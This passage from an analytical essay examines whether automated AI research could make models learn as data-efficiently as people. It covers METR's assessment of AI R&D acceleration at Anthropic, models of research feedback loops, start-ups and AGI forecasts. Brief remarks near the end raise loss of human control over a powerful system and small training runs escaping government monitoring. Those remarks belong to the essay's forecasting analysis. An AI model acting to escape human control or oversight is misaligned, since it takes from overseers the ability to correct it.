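Savings of this size could still matter a great deal for adaptation. Kim and colleagues estimated a 17.5-fold saving when adapting a model to mathematical text. In the earlier example of a job that only 50 people do, a model needs a million hours of recorded work and the workers produce 100,000 hours a year. If the same saving applied, the company would need about 57,000 hours, which it could collect in seven months instead of ten years. That would be soon enough even if the job changed every two years. A person would still learn the job in 1,000 hours. It is much less certain that a method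 that works on mathematical text would also work on recordings of people doing their jobs.

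## Whether automated research could close the gap, and when

Human researchers have made almost all the gains in sample efficiency so far, and progress has been slow. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then leave sample efficiency to the automated researchers.

If automated researchers close the gap before any system qualifies as AGI, the first AGI could learn as efficiently as a person. If research automation and AGI arrive together, the first AGI will have been trained with today's sample-inefficient methods, and only later systems could be more efficient. If AGI is defined by output, a system that can't do AI research isn't yet AGI, because that research is cognitive work. The forecast therefore depends on how much time passes between the automation of AI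 research and AGI, and on how much automated researchers improve sample efficiency in that time.

### Whether a poor learner can invent a good one

Patel's June essay left open whether systems without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining problems on the way to human-like learning. He has since become much more optimistic about automated research in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. The two views are compatible if AI research requires less learning on the job than most office work does.

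Research on pretraining efficiency does suit AI systems well. An experiment fixes the amount of text, trains a small model on it and measures the loss on text the model hasn't seen. Nobody has to grade the result, and the experiments are cheap. With a model of 300 million parameters, one pass through the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues used takes

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \times (2 \times 10^{8}) = 3.6 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations.}$$

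The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate would finish in about 70 minutes at its rated speed. The compute that trained GPT-4 would be enough for roughly 200,000 such experiments, even with 256 passes in each. An automated researcher could make progress even if it learned very little from each experiment, much as AI did in mathematics.

Small experiments can be a poor guide to how well a method works at full scale. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the compute budget, while the benefit of training first on cellular automata disappeared with a billion tokens of text. Researchers therefore have to test promising methods at full scale, and even a rich company can afford only a few such runs a year. An automated researcher would have to decide what to try next after three or four expensive results, which requires the ability to learn from very little data that current systems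 are thought to lack.

Some researchers doubt that AI will come up with the right idea to test. In September, Patel hosted a debate between OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese summary of the debate, reports that O'Neill separated research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can state the goal in advance. His example was the decision to train a network to predict text while DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. Optimising game-playing agents would never have led to that decision. O'Neill worries that AI may need another change of approach like this and be unable to make it. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects AI to make experiments far easier without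 making models "dramatically different in nature".

This objection is weaker for sample efficiency than for most open-ended science, because researchers can at least state the goal. BabyLM already tests how much language a model learns from about as many words as a child hears. A good test of general ability learned from little data would be harder to write.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

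The best outside evidence on automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast scores had risen from March 2024 until then. The table gives the results reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

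| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times also unsurprising |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

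The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace.

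Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public, though METR took no payment. Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

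The assessment is only indirect evidence about sample efficiency, because the index measures what models can do, not how much data they needed to learn it. If Anthropic's AI systems spent the year writing millions of practice tasks, scores would rise even if models learned no more from each task than before.

### What a faster pace would do to the gap

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research work. Models improve because training compute grows and algorithms get better. If the two had contributed equally, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

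Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model,

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

Unless experiment compute also grows faster, discovering improvements two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Keeping up that pace for months takes more, perhaps ten times as much, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times, which gives the model some support, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

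The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how faster research would affect pretraining efficiency. Patel and Han's experiment implied that better training recipes cut the text a model needs by a factor of about 1.9 in six years. The table shows how long that trend would take to close the gap at different speeds. Its last two rows assume that known methods and larger models have already produced all the savings that optimistic estimates give them.

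| Gap still to close | At the 2019–2025 pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | 106 years | 35 years | 11 years |
| 300-fold | 52 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| 30-fold | 31 years | 10 years | 3 years |

Under Cotra's model, the pace in the last column would require 100 times the research labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A year of research at that pace would reduce the data needed about threefold. So if automated researchers have only a year or so before AGI, speeding up the present kind of work won't be enough. They would have to find a new approach, or their progress would have to keep accelerating.

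Thousands of automated researchers working directly on sample efficiency might improve it much faster than the historical trend, but nobody has yet reported such an attempt.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a loop that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sets out in three stages:

1. More capable models do more AI research work.
2. That work increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
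3. The greater effort produces more capable models.

The loop accelerates if each turn yields a bigger improvement than the last, even with fixed compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment made him think better models add much more research labour than he had believed, but he became only slightly more confident that extra labour is useful without extra compute. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the view that labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Davidson also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had assumed, and concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

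AI models can help build better models without any gain in sample efficiency, for example if each model writes practice tasks for the next, much as Greenblatt expects. Automated research would narrow the data gap with the brain only if companies directed some of the effort at learning from less data.

If automated researchers made AI systems more sample efficient, those systems could then do research with fewer experiments. A system that understood a new training method after five experiments instead of 50 would use a tenth of the compute for the same discovery, which would ease the compute shortage that worries Davidson. But if data-efficient learning is one of the improvements that appear only at scale, even a huge number of automated researchers would have to wait for the next big training run.

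### The companies betting on less data

Several companies founded since 2024, including Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, are looking for better learning methods instead of more data. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three others.

| Company | Led by | Funding reported in 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Asher and Ben Spector, Aidan Smith | $180 million in January, $1 billion in October | Training with less data and compute |
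| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | About $1 billion in March | World models |
| Flourish | Thomas Reardon | Raising about $500 million in May | Brain-inspired AI that uses less energy |

Flapping Airplanes had no product on sale in October. Asher Spector said its premise is that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". It has worked partly on rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which saves compute but not data.

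Oak Lab is working on a different ability, building agents that learn continually from their own experience. Its founders are Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on continual backprop, an earlier algorithm that regularly resets little-used parts of a network so that the network can keep learning.

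O'Neill gives a less hopeful account of current practice. According to 张, he says that a model begins to lose general abilities when developers update it hundreds of times with small batches of examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, which preserves those abilities but also limits how much new knowledge the model gains. Solving this problem would let a model keep learning throughout a job, but it might still need far more examples than a person to learn each part of the job.

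Most public information about these companies concerns their aims and their founders' earlier research. None has shown a general model that reaches an adult's abilities using only as much data as a person receives. Their funding shows only that investors think such a model might be possible.

### When saving data is worth the trouble

The high price of expert data is, by itself, a fairly weak reason for developers to improve sample efficiency. If Greenblatt is right that they spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, getting all their data free would cut their combined spending on the two by only 5 to 9 percent. The known ways of saving data also use much more compute. For common office work, buying more examples will often be cheaper than learning more from existing ones.

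The incentive is much stronger where there is little data to buy. Robots have nothing like the internet to learn from, so the data arm of the start-up microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*. The robot maker Figure AI has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data. *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a start-up betting that most of this is unnecessary. A company that could teach a robot from 50 demonstrations would gain far more than the cost of the videos, because it could enter markets that its rivals couldn't reach however much they spent.

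A more efficient learner might also give a company a longer lead, because a learning algorithm is harder for rivals to copy than training data.

### What forecasters predict

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will have certain capabilities, but not how much data it will have learned from. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates several times this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) began estimating the date of that milestone from how much AI speeds up engineers and from AI companies' revenue.

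METR's assessment then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to make a much larger revision. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The table compares the group's new dates with other forecasts. Kokotajlo's and the researcher Ege Erdil's forecasts come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

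| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
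| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Only Sutskever's forecast is directly about how well AI learns, and it is over a year old. The other forecasts are about events, such as AGI defined by its output, that would require some ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. An AI could meet those definitions however much pretraining data it used.

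If the dates from Lifland and colleagues are right, automated researchers would take over AI research in 2027, and AI might surpass experts at nearly everything within months. The first AGI would then probably still be inefficient in pretraining, unless a breakthrough came almost at once. An efficient first AGI is much more plausible on slower forecasts such as Erdil's, whose median of 2040 for full automation could leave a decade or more of increasingly automated research before AGI.

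### The period after the first AGI

If the first AGI by output still learns inefficiently, it could do almost all existing cognitive work, because its developers would have trained it for that work. New kinds of work would be harder. In the earlier example of a job that only 50 people do, the company would still need ten years to record enough experience, compared with less than four days for a model that learned as quickly as a person.

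AI would therefore take over such work slowly, and people would keep some jobs longer because few others did them. Companies would go on paying workers to record what they do. Developers could shorten the wait by retraining more often, which would get new data into a model sooner, but somebody would still have to produce the data. The participants in the September debate expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour.

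Slow learning of this kind might not make AI less powerful. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026) that people could have very little chance of competing with or controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Such a system could be very bad at running a particular restaurant but far better than people at hacking, engineering and research.

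An AGI would spread much faster if it learned as efficiently as a person. A company could put a copy in any job and expect it to be competent within months, without first collecting a dataset. The copies would also diverge as each learned its own workplace, so testing a model before release would reveal less about how its copies would behave a year later.

Large training runs might also become unnecessary. If a model with five trillion parameters needed only the 270 million tokens a person takes in by 18, one pass would use about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. That is a 2,500th of what GPT-4 used, and 1,000 gaming cards could do it in a little over a day if they had enough memory. Governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss such a run. But if the model had to go over the same text 256 times, the cards would need more than nine months. So how easily other groups could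 build such a system depends on how many passes over the text it needs, as well as how much text.
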